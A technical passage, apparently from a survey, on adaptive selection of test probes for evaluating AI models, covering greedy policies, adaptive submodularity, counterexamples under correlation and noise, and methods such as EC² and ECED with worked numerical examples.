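The newest general bound is not the lowest in this example. Its advantage is that it does not grow with n, but here it is lower than the bound of Esfandiari and colleagues only when there are more than six million probes. A limit of 224 probes is also uninformative for a benchmark of 200 items, because running every item takes only 200.

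These numbers are far too pessimistic as forecasts. Al-Thani and colleagues tested the greedy policy on a medical database that lists the symptoms of 415 toxins. The policy had to identify a toxin by asking about symptoms one at a time from a list of 79. Removing duplicates left about 400 equally likely candidates, for which the theorem gives a factor of 28. In the largest version, the greedy policy needed 8.7 questions on average. Multiplying that by 28 gives about 245, three times the number of symptoms.

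In practice, the greedy policy used at most 0.03% more questions than a lower limit that applies to any sequence of yes/no questions. When the researchers kept only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, which made the problem harder, it still used at most 4% more than the limit. However, both tests favoured the greedy policy because the answers contained no noise, the prior was exactly right, and many symptoms split the candidates almost evenly. The researchers also filled in unknown answers at random, which may have made the splits more even.

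### Capping the objective

The theorems for average cost require the objective to have the same maximum, Q, under every realization. Many natural objectives don't meet this requirement. For example, if the objective f counts the skills a model demonstrates, one model might be able to reach 100 and another 140. Golovin and Krause suggest capping the objective at a value that every realization can reach, which here gives min(f, 100). This relies on their claim that capping preserves the two basic conditions.

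Esfandiari and colleagues use a counterexample with three probes to show that capping an adaptive submodular objective can make it lose that property. Probes x and y are independent fair coin flips. Either one alone has value 1. Together they have value 2 if the flips match and 0 if they differ, so the second flip adds zero on average. Probe z always adds 1. No probe's expected gain ever rises, so the objective is adaptive submodular. If the objective is capped at 1, z adds nothing after x alone, because the value is already 1. If y then comes out different from x, the value falls to 0 and z adds 1. The gain of z has risen from 0 to 1, which adaptive submodularity does not allow.

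In that example a bad outcome can lower the objective, which the stronger conditions rule out. Capping can fail even when no outcome lowers the objective. In an invented case, half of all models are steady and always score 1 point on a certain task, while the rest are erratic and score 0 or 2 with equal probability. A separate probe reveals which kind a model is but earns no points. Without a cap, the task's expected gain is 1 point both before and after the probe, whatever the probe shows. With a cap of 1 point, the expected gain is 0.75 before the probe, because an erratic model's second point no longer counts, and it rises to 1 if the probe shows that the model is steady.

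If the objective is monotone and submodular as a function of the probes and outcomes seen, so is the capped version, and independent outcomes then make the capped version adaptive submodular. When outcomes are correlated, an evaluator has to check that the capped objective itself is adaptive submodular before relying on any of these bounds.

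## Counterexamples: how correlation and noise break the condition

Adaptive submodularity fails if even one possible result makes another probe more valuable. Correlated results have this effect when the evaluator counts passes or failures, and noisy results can have it when the evaluator measures information. Greedy selection still does as well as any policy in some of these cases, but in others it collects only a small fraction of the best possible value.

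### Counting passes

Golovin and Krause give a simple counterexample. Half of all models pass every probe, the other half fail every probe, and the evaluator wants to collect passes. Before testing, each probe has an expected gain of 1/2. After one pass, the evaluator knows that the model passes everything, so each remaining probe has a gain of 1. The prior causes this failure, since the objective simply adds up passes for any fixed realization and is therefore submodular.

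The four-profile example shows the same effect with a weaker correlation. A pass on B raises the pass probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9. When the goal was to rule out profiles, a pass on B lowered the gain of A from 0.50 to 0.09. The same prior therefore satisfies the condition for one goal but not for another.

For an evaluator who counts passes, any correlation breaks the condition. A's possible pass probabilities after B runs must average out to its pass probability before. So if a failure on B would lower A's pass probability, and with it the gain, a pass on B must raise both. For the gains never to rise, no result can change them, which means that all outcomes are independent. The same argument applies to counting failures.

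Greedy selection is still optimal in both examples. The probes are interchangeable, so every order collects the same average number of passes.

Without the condition, the evaluator loses the tools that depend on it, such as the upper bound computed during a run. In an invented example, half of all models pass all ten tasks in one group and fail all ten in a second group, and the other half do the reverse. Each task starts with a gain of 1/2, so the bound implies that no policy can average more than 5 passes with ten probes. But the greedy policy averages 9.5, the best possible, by trying one task, then staying with that group if the model passes and switching if it fails.

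### A surprising result about a rare capability

Noise can break the condition even when the probes share only their target. Suppose 1% of models have a certain capability, and each probe correctly identifies whether a model has it 90% of the time, with independent errors. The evaluator measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certainty. A probe's expected gain is the average fall in entropy, known as information gain.

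| Record | Probability of the capability | Information gain of the next probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 0.025 bits |
| One positive result | 8.3% | 0.181 bits |
| One negative result | 0.1% | 0.003 bits |

A positive result is surprising and leaves the evaluator less certain than before, so the next probe has more uncertainty to remove. The next probe's gain is seven times that of the first. This requires noise, because a noiseless first probe would remove all the uncertainty and every later probe would have zero gain.

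On average, the second probe is still worth less than the first. A positive result comes up 10.8% of the time, so the average gain of the second probe is 0.108 × 0.181 + 0.892 × 0.003, or about 0.022 bits. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves the general result that information gain is submodular for sets of tests chosen in advance when outcomes are independent given the target. Information gain is not adaptive submodular, however, because a positive result can raise the gain of the next probe.

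Greedy selection does no harm here either, since the probes are identical. When probes differ, a separate theorem gives a guarantee for greedy information gain as long as outcomes are independent given the target. A stopping rule based on the gain is riskier. An evaluator who stops when no probe has an expected gain of at least 0.05 bits would never start testing for this capability, even though a single positive result would raise the next probe's expected gain above 0.15 bits.

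The problem is worse if the evaluator measures gain by the accuracy of the final verdict. If the prior probability of the capability is 1%, the sensible verdict before testing is "no". One positive result raises the probability to 8.3%, a second raises it to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. Only the third changes the verdict, so the first probe adds nothing to expected accuracy, and neither does the second, whatever the first one showed. After two positive results, however, the third probe raises expected accuracy from 55% to 90%.

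*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that this kind of objective is not submodular even when tests are independent given the target, and gives the same reason, that several observations may be needed to justify a different decision. In the example, every probe has a gain of zero at the start, so a greedy evaluator ranks a probe that is right 90% of the time no higher than one that is right half the time. It may therefore spend its whole budget on uninformative probes.

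### Failures that come in families

Correlation can also make greedy selection do badly when the goal is to find as many failures as possible. In another invented example, an evaluator has 20 probes. Some tasks are unrelated to all the others, and the model fails each with probability 0.25. The rest belong to families of near-duplicates. The model fails every task in a family with probability 0.2 and otherwise passes them all, independently of the other families.

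The greedy rule selects an unrelated task because the model has a 0.25 chance of failing it, compared with 0.2 for a task from an untried family. The result gives no information about the families, so the rule selects unrelated tasks for all 20 runs and finds 5 failures on average. A better policy tries one task from each family until the model fails, then stays in that family. It averages 16 failures if there are enough families and each is large enough. Greedy selection finds 31% of that, about half of what the theorem would guarantee if the condition held.

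The loss grows when failures are rare and the budget is large. If unrelated tasks fail 2% of the time, families fail 1% of the time and the budget is 1,000 probes, greedy selection finds 20 failures on average, while searching the families finds about 900.

In the first version, an evaluator who planned two probes ahead would avoid the mistake. Two unrelated tasks yield 0.5 failures on average, while starting with a family task yields 0.6: 0.2 from the task itself, 0.2 from a second task in the same family if the first one fails, and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from an unrelated task if it does not. In machine learning, collecting positive cases from a large pool is called active search, and drug discovery is a common application. *Cost Effective Active Search* (Jiang, Garnett and Moseley, 2019) cites a comparison on 360 drug-discovery datasets in which planning two steps ahead did significantly better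 than greedy search most of the time.

However, *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) cites a proof that a policy looking any fixed number of steps ahead can be arbitrarily worse than one that looks further.

### When one failure is enough

Greedy selection is much safer if the evaluator needs only one failure. Suppose a model fails exactly one of ten tasks, and each task has a 1/10 probability of being the one it fails. If it passes the first task, the probability for each of the others rises to 1/9, which breaks the condition.

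But the search ends at the first failure, so the evaluator chooses another task only if the model has passed every task so far. A policy is therefore an order in which to run the tasks, and adapting to results makes no difference. Golovin and Krause describe a result by Feige and colleagues (2004) for the equivalent ordering problem. The greedy order needs at most four times as many tests on average as the best order, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP.

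The factor of 4 applies to any pattern of correlation, as long as at least one task produces a failure. Ghuge and colleagues reduce it to 2 for a strict form of negative dependence, in which failures on some tasks make failures on others less likely, as in the example with ten tasks.

Greedy selection can still miss the best order. Jiang and colleagues show that when one positive case is left to find and at least three probes are available, the probe most likely to be positive is not always the best choice. A less likely probe may leave better options if it comes out negative.

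### Results that are informative only together

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's result changes when a question is reworded. The model passes each version of the question independently with probability 1/2, and the target is "yes" if the model passes exactly one version. The evaluator can also run weak detectors, such as tests of general sensitivity to wording, each of which identifies the target correctly 60% of the time.

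With a budget of two probes, the candidates compare as follows.

| Two probes | Information gain of the first | Total information gain | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors (greedy choice) | 0.029 bits | 0.057 bits | 60% |
| Original and reworded question | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |

Asking the original question first has no gain, because a pass on it does not help predict whether the reworded result will match. The greedy rule therefore selects a detector. A second detector does not make the verdict more accurate, because it either agrees with the first or disagrees and leaves the evaluator with an even chance. Adding more detectors does not raise the gain from the original question, since its result alone is still unrelated to the target. With an unlimited supply of detectors, a greedy evaluator would need about 65 to reach 95% accuracy, whereas the two ordinary questions, original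 and reworded, would have given certainty.

Mathematically, the target is the "exclusive or" of two fair coin flips, an example that *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* uses to show that information gain is not submodular in general. The two results are independent while the target is unknown, but once the evaluator knows that the answer is "no change", they must match. Because the results are dependent given the target, greedy information gain loses the protection it has in the rare-capability example.

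The same failure can occur even when all the outcomes are independent and free of noise. Suppose the evaluator has two routine tasks instead of the detectors, the model passes each 99% of the time, and the evaluator wants to know those results as well as the effect of rewording. Each routine task provides 0.08 bits of information. The greedy rule selects both, for a total of 0.16 bits, while the original and reworded questions together would have provided 1 bit.

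Milder cases are probably more common than an exact "exclusive or". *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which studies how to choose measurements that cost money, gives an example where the target is the sum of two independent quantities and random noise, all with the same variance. For AI tests, the sum could be an overall score that depends on two unrelated skills. Measuring one skill gives 0.203 nats of information about the total (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the other skill is already known, the same measurement gives 0.347 nats, because noise is then the only other source of variation in the total. The paper calls such measurements complements, as opposed to substitutes, which lose value once the other is known. Greedy selection loses nothing here, since there are only two measurements and each has some value from the start.

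### A test that tells the evaluator how to read the others

The loss can grow with the size of the problem. Chen and colleagues adapt an example from Golovin and colleagues that also works for AI tests. A model has exactly one of 1,024 possible faults, all equally likely. The evaluator can choose from three kinds of test:

- Ten screening tests each report one binary digit of the fault's number, but half of all models give every screening answer in reverse.
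- One calibration test shows whether the model reverses its answers.
- Another 1,024 tests each check for one particular fault.

A good policy runs the calibration test and then the ten screening tests, which identifies the fault in 11 steps. The greedy rule never starts this sequence, because the calibration test gives no information about the fault and a single screening result gives none until the evaluator knows how to read it. A check for one particular fault has a tiny but positive gain, so the greedy evaluator checks the faults one by one and needs about 512 tests on average. Ruling out one fault leaves the rest of the problem unchanged, so these single-fault checks have the larger gain at every step. With n combinations of fault and answer style, greedy selection needs about n/(4 log₂ n) times as many tests as the good policy.

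Greedy selection can also fail when its objective satisfies the condition but doesn't match what the evaluator wants to know. Golovin and colleagues describe a case in which a model has one of n equally likely profiles, test i passes only under profile i, and the evaluator wants to know only whether the model has profile n. Test n alone answers this. An evaluator who tries to rule out as many profiles as possible sees the same gain for every test and may leave test n until last, which takes about 50 tests on average when n is 100. The example relies on ties, but making profile n slightly less likely than the others would force test n to come last.

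Golovin and colleagues attribute the failure of greedy information gain to complementary tests, which are worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. They replace information gain with an objective that concerns only the target and has no such complementarity.

### Problems that no efficient policy can solve

Planning further ahead would solve the small examples above. Other problems defeat every policy that an evaluator could compute in a reasonable time.

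Golovin and Krause prove this with an example they call "treasure hunting". A treasure is hidden at one of many locations, and only one of a large number of maps correctly shows where. Reading only a small part of a map reveals nothing. Solving a puzzle, which is spread over further probes, identifies the real map. A policy with unlimited computing power can read and solve the puzzle, read the real map and go straight to the treasure. An efficient policy has to guess, because solving the puzzle requires a calculation on a large matrix that is believed to be intractable.

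The theorem shows that, for problems with n probes in which the objective is only a count, no efficient policy can guarantee a value within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any ε above zero. This is nearly as bad as possible, since a factor of n would be trivial here. Giving the efficient policy a larger budget helps only in proportion to the budget's size. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes, does not collapse to its second level, an assumption most complexity theorists believe.

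Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker bound with a simpler construction and no such assumption. The evaluator wants to find a fixed number of positive cases and can query the prior for the probability of any outcome given any record. A small secret set of probes encodes the location of a large clump of positives. With unlimited computing power, the evaluator could check every small set of probes against the prior, without running them, until one revealed the clump. An efficient policy can check only a tiny fraction of these sets and will almost certainly miss the secret one. It therefore needs more probes than the best policy, by a factor of at least order n^0.16, the figure Ghuge and colleagues cite.

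*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* shows that, with a fixed budget, no efficient policy can guarantee any constant fraction of the best number of positives. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) shows that the result still holds when each further failure of the same type earns less credit, because a prior can still hide a secret set.

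These theorems limit every efficient policy, so they give no reason to replace greedy selection. They also depend on priors built to hide information. A prior estimated from the scores of earlier AI models is unlikely to hide information in this way, and Ghuge and colleagues' result for shared hidden causes shows that a known structure can restore a good guarantee. However, no efficient policy has a useful general guarantee if the evaluator allows for arbitrary correlation.

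### Claims about untested tasks

The problems so far assume that the evaluator has a prior. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask what an evaluator can establish without one, using any adaptive choice of queries. They model the AI system as a Boolean circuit of limited size that passes or fails on each of 2^n possible inputs. The evaluator wants to know how many inputs it fails on.

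Their proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on a single block of consecutive inputs at a random position. Suppose there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, each 40 bits long, and the block contains 201 of them. Even with 1.3 billion queries, the evaluator has at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. If every query passes, the true number of failures could be 0 or 201, and any estimate will be wrong by more than 100 in at least one case. Adaptive selection does not help, because passes do not reveal where the block is. Restricting the model to simple circuits does not help either, since a small circuit can recognise such a block.

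The average score is much easier to estimate. A random sample of tasks estimates it well no matter how the model's errors are correlated, since 201 failures in a trillion hardly affect an average. Wu and colleagues extend this to an evaluator who needs a separate average for each of many settings in which the model will be used. The required sample grows in proportion to the number of settings if they share no tasks, but only with the logarithm of that number if one common pool of tasks represents them all well.

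Certifying that a model makes no errors requires some known link between tested and untested tasks. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that follows a parity rule, failing whenever certain input bits contain an odd number of ones. Any such rule makes the model fail on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests would reveal that it makes errors. Correlation therefore also makes a small test informative. If all outcomes were independent, the results on 100 tasks would give no information about any task outside the sample.

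### Goals and kinds of dependence

In the table below, "greedy is safe" means that greedy selection has a guarantee from another source. That guarantee is the factor of 4 for finding one failure and, for information gain, the separate theorem for outcomes that are independent given the target. "Greedy can fail" describes the worst case, so greedy selection can still do well in those cells. For example, it is optimal when models pass everything or fail everything, which is a case that belongs in a "greedy can fail" cell.

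| Goal | Outcomes independent of each other | Noisy outcomes, independent given the target | Outcomes correlated in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out profiles | Condition holds | Not applicable, because a noisy result rules nothing out | Condition holds if there is no noise |
| Find one pass or failure | Condition holds | Condition can fail, but greedy is safe | Condition can fail, but greedy is safe |
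| Count passes or failures | Condition holds | Greedy can fail | Greedy can fail |
| Gain information about the target | Greedy can fail | Condition can fail, but greedy is safe | Greedy can fail |
| Improve the accuracy of the verdict | Greedy can fail | Greedy can fail | Greedy can fail |

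## Proofs for noisy and dependent tests

Greedy selection by information gain has a guarantee for noisy tests, even though a test's expected gain can rise as results come in. Chen, Hassani and colleagues proved in *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) that if outcomes are independent given the target, k greedily chosen tests give nearly as much information about the target as any policy could get from k tests. The result covers persistent noise, which repeating a test doesn't remove. It requires separability, which roughly means that the underlying outcomes remain distinguishable despite the noise. When separability is too low, the greedy rule can fail to select informative tests.

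An evaluator may care more about how many probes it takes to reach a confident answer. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, give a limit on this number for pass/fail probes. They assume that the target determines each outcome, except that noise flips it with probability r. Let h(q) be the entropy of an event with probability q. A probe that the model currently has probability q of passing then gives h(q) − h(r) bits of information about the target. Suppose there is always a probe whose pass probability is within d of one half, until the evaluator is confident enough to stop. Every greedy probe then gains at least h(½ + d) − h(r) bits. The total cannot exceed the initial uncertainty H, so the average number of probes is at most

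H / (h(½ + d) − h(r)).

With 1,000 equally likely targets, H is about 10 bits. If d is 0.2, the limit is 11 probes without noise and 24 with 10% noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured d at 0.22 and 0.17 on two image datasets, where each probe was a question about an attribute of the pictured animal.

This argument doesn't need diminishing gains, so it also covers the rare capability that 1% of models have. If the evaluator stops at 99.5% confidence, the upper limit on the average number of probes is 3.3, and the true average is about 1.3.

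### Why a hidden profile breaks the guarantee

Both results require outcomes that are independent given the target. To see why, let H(B) be the uncertainty about the result of probe B. Averaged over the results of an earlier probe A, the information gain of B is

H(B | A) − H(B | A, target).

If A and B are independent given the target, running A doesn't change the second term. It also can't increase the first term, so it never raises the average gain of B.

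In the reworded-question example, A is the original question, B is the reworded one, and the target is whether the model passes exactly one of them. Given only the target, the result of B has 1 bit of uncertainty. Given the target and the result of A, the result of B is certain. The second term therefore falls from 1 to 0 bits, and the gain of B rises from 0 to 1 bit.

The same thing can happen whenever several profiles share a target. The evaluator could restore independence by treating the whole profile as the target, but would then use probes to distinguish profiles that lead to the same answer.

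### Cutting the links between profiles

Golovin and colleagues' method, EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), replaces information gain with an objective that credits a probe for separating profiles with different targets.

1. Draw a link between every two profiles that have different targets.
2. Give each link a weight equal to the product of the two profiles' prior probabilities.
3. For each possible outcome of a probe, add up the weight of the links it would cut. An outcome cuts a link if it is impossible under at least one of the two profiles.
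4. Run the probe with the largest expected cut, or the largest expected cut per unit of cost.
5. Stop when no links are left, because all the remaining profiles then have the same target.

In the reworded-question example, there are four profiles with probability 0.25 each. The target is "no" for the profiles that pass both questions or fail both, and "yes" for the other two. This makes four links, each with a weight of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. Whether the model passes or fails the original question, two profiles remain, with one link between them. The original question therefore cuts 0.1875 of the 0.25, although its information gain is zero. The weak detectors, which are right 60% of the time, cut nothing because every profile can produce either result. The greedy rule now picks the original question and then the reworded one, which cuts the last link.

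EC² also works on the example with 1,024 faults and a calibration test. At the start, the calibration test and the screening tests each cut three quarters of the weight, while a check on a single fault cuts about 0.3%. EC² therefore finds the fault in 11 tests, the same number as the good policy.

Golovin and colleagues proved that the weight cut is adaptive submodular for any prior over profiles. The reason, similar to the one for ruling out profiles, is that results only remove profiles, and removing a profile never raises the expected cut of another probe. Here too, the evaluator must keep the weights in units of the original prior. Rescaling them after each result would give the original question a gain of zero again, because the two targets stay equally likely.

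Golovin and colleagues derived that the average cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the cost of the best policy, where p_min is the probability of the least likely profile. They relied on the average-cost theorem, but Nan and Saligrama later found an error in its proof. The newer proof by Al-Thani and colleagues also applies to EC² and gives a limit four times as large. For the 2,048 combinations of fault and answer style, the original factor is about 16 and the newer one is about 65.

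The evaluator doesn't have to list all the links, which could number in the billions. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the prior probabilities that remain for each target, the remaining weight is half of (m₁ + m₂ + …)² − (m₁² + m₂² + …). Computing a probe's expected cut takes one pass through the profiles. With 20 skills and 500 probes, each choice still takes about 500 million operations.

### Treating noise as extra profiles

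EC² requires each profile to determine every outcome. Golovin and colleagues extend it to noisy tests by making the noise part of the profile. Suppose an evaluator has ten probes and knows that exactly one result will be wrong, but not which one. The evaluator replaces each profile with ten copies, each with a different result flipped and all with the original target. If any two profiles with different targets differ on at least three probes, the evaluator can still identify the target with certainty. The same method can represent any pattern of correlated noise.

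Even running every test would often leave some doubt. In that case, Golovin and colleagues redefine the target as the decision the evaluator would make after seeing all the test results. The method is designed to reach that decision with as few tests as possible, whether or not the decision is correct.

The number of copies is a serious drawback. In the reworded-question example, suppose there are 100 detectors and the profile records whether each one is right. A detector's result then rules out copies and cuts links. If the result is "yes", the remaining probability is 0.3 for the target "yes" and 0.2 for "no". The remaining weight is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the detector cuts 0.19, slightly more than the 0.1875 cut by the original question. A detector still cuts more than the question after every further result. The greedy rule therefore runs all 100 detectors before it asks the two questions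 that determine the target, using 102 probes instead of 2.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the least likely copy has probability 0.25 × 0.4^100, which makes the theorem's factor 187 in the original version and 748 in the newer one.

Golovin and colleagues also tested a faster approximation, EffECXtive, which avoids listing the copies. It picks the probe that most reduces the Gibbs error of the target, the upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict described earlier. They simulated 1,000 people who each chose between lotteries according to one of four economic theories, and tried to identify each person's theory. With the theories' parameters fixed, EffECXtive was more accurate than information gain, while three other greedy rules, including generalized binary search, did worse than picking tests at random. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain was slightly more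 accurate than EffECXtive. EffECXtive also rescales the probabilities after each result, so it scores the original question in the rewording example at zero.

### Discounting links instead of cutting them

Another approach keeps the original profiles and reduces the weight of a link when a result makes its profiles less likely. Chen and colleagues use three profiles to show why the weight can't simply be multiplied by the probability of the observed outcome under each of the link's two profiles.

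| Profile | Probability | Target | Probe 1 passes | Probe 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | yes | half the time | always |
| 2 | 0.4 | yes | half the time | never |
| 3 | 0.4 | no | half the time | never |

Profile 3 has a link to profile 1 with weight 0.08 and a link to profile 2 with weight 0.16, for a total of 0.24. Probe 1 is a coin flip, so it gives no information about the profile. Each outcome has probability one half under every profile, so each link keeps only a quarter of its weight, and the probe appears to remove 0.18. Probe 2 is informative. The model passes it with probability 0.2, which leaves only profile 1 and removes all 0.24. The model fails it with probability 0.8, which removes only the link of 0.08. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.112, which is less than 0.18, so the greedy rule selects the coin flip.

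This rule gives the same gains as making noisy copies of the profiles, so it also favours the detectors in the rewording example.

Chen and colleagues use ECED ("equivalence class edge discounting") to correct the problem. For each profile, they divide the probability of the observed outcome by that of the profile's most likely outcome. The ratio is 1 if the most likely outcome occurs and less than 1 otherwise. ECED scores a probe by how much weight it would remove if each link's weight were multiplied by the ratios of its two profiles. A coin flip has a ratio of 1 under every profile, so it removes no weight.

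ECED also corrects for uninformative probes where one outcome is much more likely than the other. If models of every profile pass a probe 90% of the time, a failure gives a ratio of 1/9 for all profiles and would seem to remove a lot of weight. ECED subtracts the part of the reduction that is common to all profiles, so the probe scores zero.

| Example | Probe | Plain discounting | ECED |
|---|---|---|---|
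| Three profiles | Coin flip | 0.18 | 0 |
| Three profiles | Informative probe | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Reworded question | Detector, 60% accurate | 0.19 | 0.083 |
| Reworded question | Original question | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The new score is used only to choose probes. After each result, the evaluator updates the weights with the actual probabilities, following Bayes' rule.

ECED stops crediting tests for noise but still credits them for measuring irrelevant skills. Suppose the profiles also record whether a model can write Latin verse, which half of all models can do, and the target is still the effect of rewording. A noise-free test of Latin verse halves the remaining probability of each target and so cuts 0.1875, as much as the original question. An evaluator should therefore leave out skills that have no bearing on the target or on how to interpret the other probes.

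### What the ECED theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the number of probes needed to bring the average error rate of the final verdict below a level α. Let n be the number of profiles, and let c be the smallest value of (1 − 2r)² over all probes, where r is a probe's noise rate. Chen and colleagues prove that ECED needs a number of probes of order

(k / c) × (log(kn/α) × log(n/α))².

Here k is the largest number of probes the best policy could need to reach a stricter error rate, of order α / (log n × log(1/α))².

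These guarantees are numerically weak. With 1,024 profiles, k = 10 and α = 5%, the squared logarithms come to about 15,000, even with natural logarithms and all the hidden constants set to 1. The best policy in the comparison would have to reach an error rate of about 0.01% rather than 5%. Noise adds a further factor of 1/c, which is 1.6 for a noise rate of 10% and 25 for a rate of 40%. The theorem is useful because it shows that the number of tests grows only with powers of logarithms, whereas with greedy information gain it can grow almost in proportion to n.

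The error rate is not adaptive submodular, so the proof instead tracks a sum of entropy terms that is small only when the error rate is small. Apart from a small correction, each ECED probe lowers this sum by at least (1 − 2r)²/16 times the weight the probe would cut if its result were noise-free. The noise-free objective is the EC² objective, which is adaptive submodular, so the best single probe cuts at least 1/k of what the best k-probe policy could cut. The comparison with the noise-free case is still valid because telling that policy afterwards which results were wrong cannot worsen its verdicts.

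The theorem assumes that

- every probe has two possible outcomes,
- the evaluator knows the prior and all the outcome probabilities,
- errors on different probes are independent, and
- each probe has the same noise rate under every profile.

The last assumption is hard to meet with multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that lacks the skill will guess correctly 25% of the time, while one that has it may answer wrongly only 5% of the time, so the noise rate differs between profiles. ECED can still compute its scores, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

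Chen and colleagues compared ECED with other greedy rules on three problems. In the first, they tried to identify which of six economic theories best explained a person's choices between lotteries, using a pool of about 16,000 tests. Over 1,000 random trials, ECED and plain discounting performed about equally well, so the flaw in plain discounting did no visible harm there. A rule designed to identify the exact profile did much worse.

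The second problem was to learn a person's preferences from pairwise comparisons, with 20 possible targets. Over 1,000 trials, ECED had lower error rates than all the other rules. Plain discounting did poorly, perhaps because it selected noisy, uninformative comparisons. When the answers were almost free of noise, ECED reached zero error after about 12 tests, compared with the minimum of five yes/no answers that any method would need to tell 20 targets apart. With more noise, ECED needed many more tests.

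The third problem was training classifiers on two small datasets with a 2% noise rate, and there ECED performed only about as well as two standard methods. Its advantage over simpler rules therefore seems to depend on how noisy the probes are and how much the noise varies between them.

### When the condition nearly holds

An evaluator cannot always change the objective, for example when the goal is to count failures. Two measures of how far an objective is from being adaptive submodular give a weaker guarantee for the ordinary greedy policy.

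The simpler one is in *Weak Adaptive Submodularity and Group-Based Active Diagnosis with Applications to State Estimation* (Yong, Gao and Ozay, 2017), which lets a probe's expected gain rise as results come in, by at most a factor ζ. If the objective is adaptive monotone, k greedy probes then achieve at least a fraction 1 − exp(−1/ζ) of the best value. The formula is the same as for an evaluator who always picks a probe with at least 1/ζ of the largest gain.

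*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* uses an average in place of the worst single rise. Its adaptive submodularity ratio is the smallest possible value of

Σ P(π runs e | ψ) × Δ(e | ψ) / Δ(π | ψ),

where the sum runs over all probes e, and Δ(π | ψ) is the total expected gain of carrying out policy π after record ψ. The numerator adds up what the policy's probes appear to be worth at ψ, weighting each by the chance that the policy runs it. The denominator is what the policy actually gains. The smallest value is taken over all records and all policies of up to k probes, and the guarantee is 1 − exp(−ratio).

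Suppose a model fails exactly one of ten tasks, all equally likely, and a policy runs them until it finds the failure. It runs the first task with probability 1, the second with probability 0.9, and so on down to 0.1 for the last. On average it runs 5.5 tasks, each with an initial gain of 0.1, so the numerator is 0.55. The policy always finds the failure, so the denominator is 1 and the ratio is 0.55.

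The ratio is always at least 1/ζ, so its guarantee is at least as strong as the one based on ζ. The table compares the two measures on cases from the counterexamples above. The objective is the number of passes or failures in every row except the last, where it is information about the target.

| Example | ζ | Guarantee from ζ | Ratio | Guarantee from ratio | Greedy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
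| One failure among ten tasks, 10 probes | 10 | 10% | 0.55 | 42% | 100% |
| Two groups of ten tasks, 10 probes | 2 | 39% | 0.53 | 41% | 100% |
| Failures in families, 20 probes | 5 | 18% | at most 0.25 | at most 22% | 31% |
| Reworded question, 2 probes | infinite | 0% | 0 | 0% | 6% |

Both measures correctly give no guarantee in the last case, but they also give low guarantees in the first two, where greedy selection is optimal. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence that greedy selection will do badly.

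Computing the ratio exactly looks infeasible for a real test bank. With 500 pass/fail probes, there are more than 10^41 possible records of 20 outcomes. For each record, the evaluator would have to search through all policies of up to k probes, which is much like searching for the best policy. Trying a few records and policies gives only an upper limit on the ratio, as in the third row of the table. Such a limit can show that the guarantee is weak but not that it is strong. A useful lower limit has to come from a proof about the structure of the problem.

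*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* gives such a proof for an advertising problem, and the proof also applies to tests. Suppose each task may demonstrate several skills, running it reveals which ones, and the objective is the number of skills demonstrated at least once. Whether one task demonstrates a given skill may be correlated in any way with whether other tasks do, but different skills must be independent. For k probes, the ratio is then at least (k + 1)/(2k), which is 0.55 for ten probes and never falls below one half. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 39% of the best value for any budget. This bound on the ratio cannot be improved, and the example with one failure among ten tasks attains it.

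The paper's other lower limit, which applies when the evaluator selects measurements to predict a quantity by linear regression, is less encouraging for redundant tests. It equals the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any set of measurements that could come up. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.9, such as the near-duplicate chemistry benchmarks, lower it to 0.1 or less, so the guarantee is at most 10%.

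Yong and colleagues apply their measure to finding a target when several profiles share it. They directly use the prior probability of the targets ruled out so far as their objective. In the reworded-question example, the original question rules out neither target, so its gain is zero and no finite ζ exists. Simple greedy selection still did as well as an exhaustive search in experiments on an aircraft's electrical system where some sensors were permanently faulty. Sensor faults make the number of profiles grow quickly. Ten sensors that can each fail in two ways have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of working and faulty states.

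### Correlation with a known structure

One can also design a method around the source of the correlation. Ghuge and colleagues do this for collecting k failures on tasks that each need two independent skills, and their method comes within a factor of order log k of the best adaptive policy.

The problem would be much easier if the evaluator could test skills directly. Skills are independent of each other, and a missing skill guarantees failure on every task that needs it, so the evaluator would only have to check skills until the guaranteed failures added up to k. An adaptive method within a factor of 3 of the best exists for that problem.

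When a task needs two skills, a failure does not show which one is missing. Suppose the model lacks each skill independently with probability 0.2. A pass shows that it has both. After a failure, each skill is missing with probability 0.56, but both are missing with probability only 0.11, compared with 0.31 if they were independent. The skills are now correlated, so the method for independent skills no longer applies. Ghuge and colleagues therefore run further tasks that share skills with the failed one, in a recursive order that leaves the unresolved skills independent again. They work in phases, and log k arises because each phase halves the number of failures still needed, so finding 100 failures takes about seven phases.

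For tasks that need up to ρ skills, the factor is ρ² log k. One ρ comes from the extra probes needed to restore independence, and the other comes from slower progress in each phase. If tasks need up to five skills, ρ² is 25.

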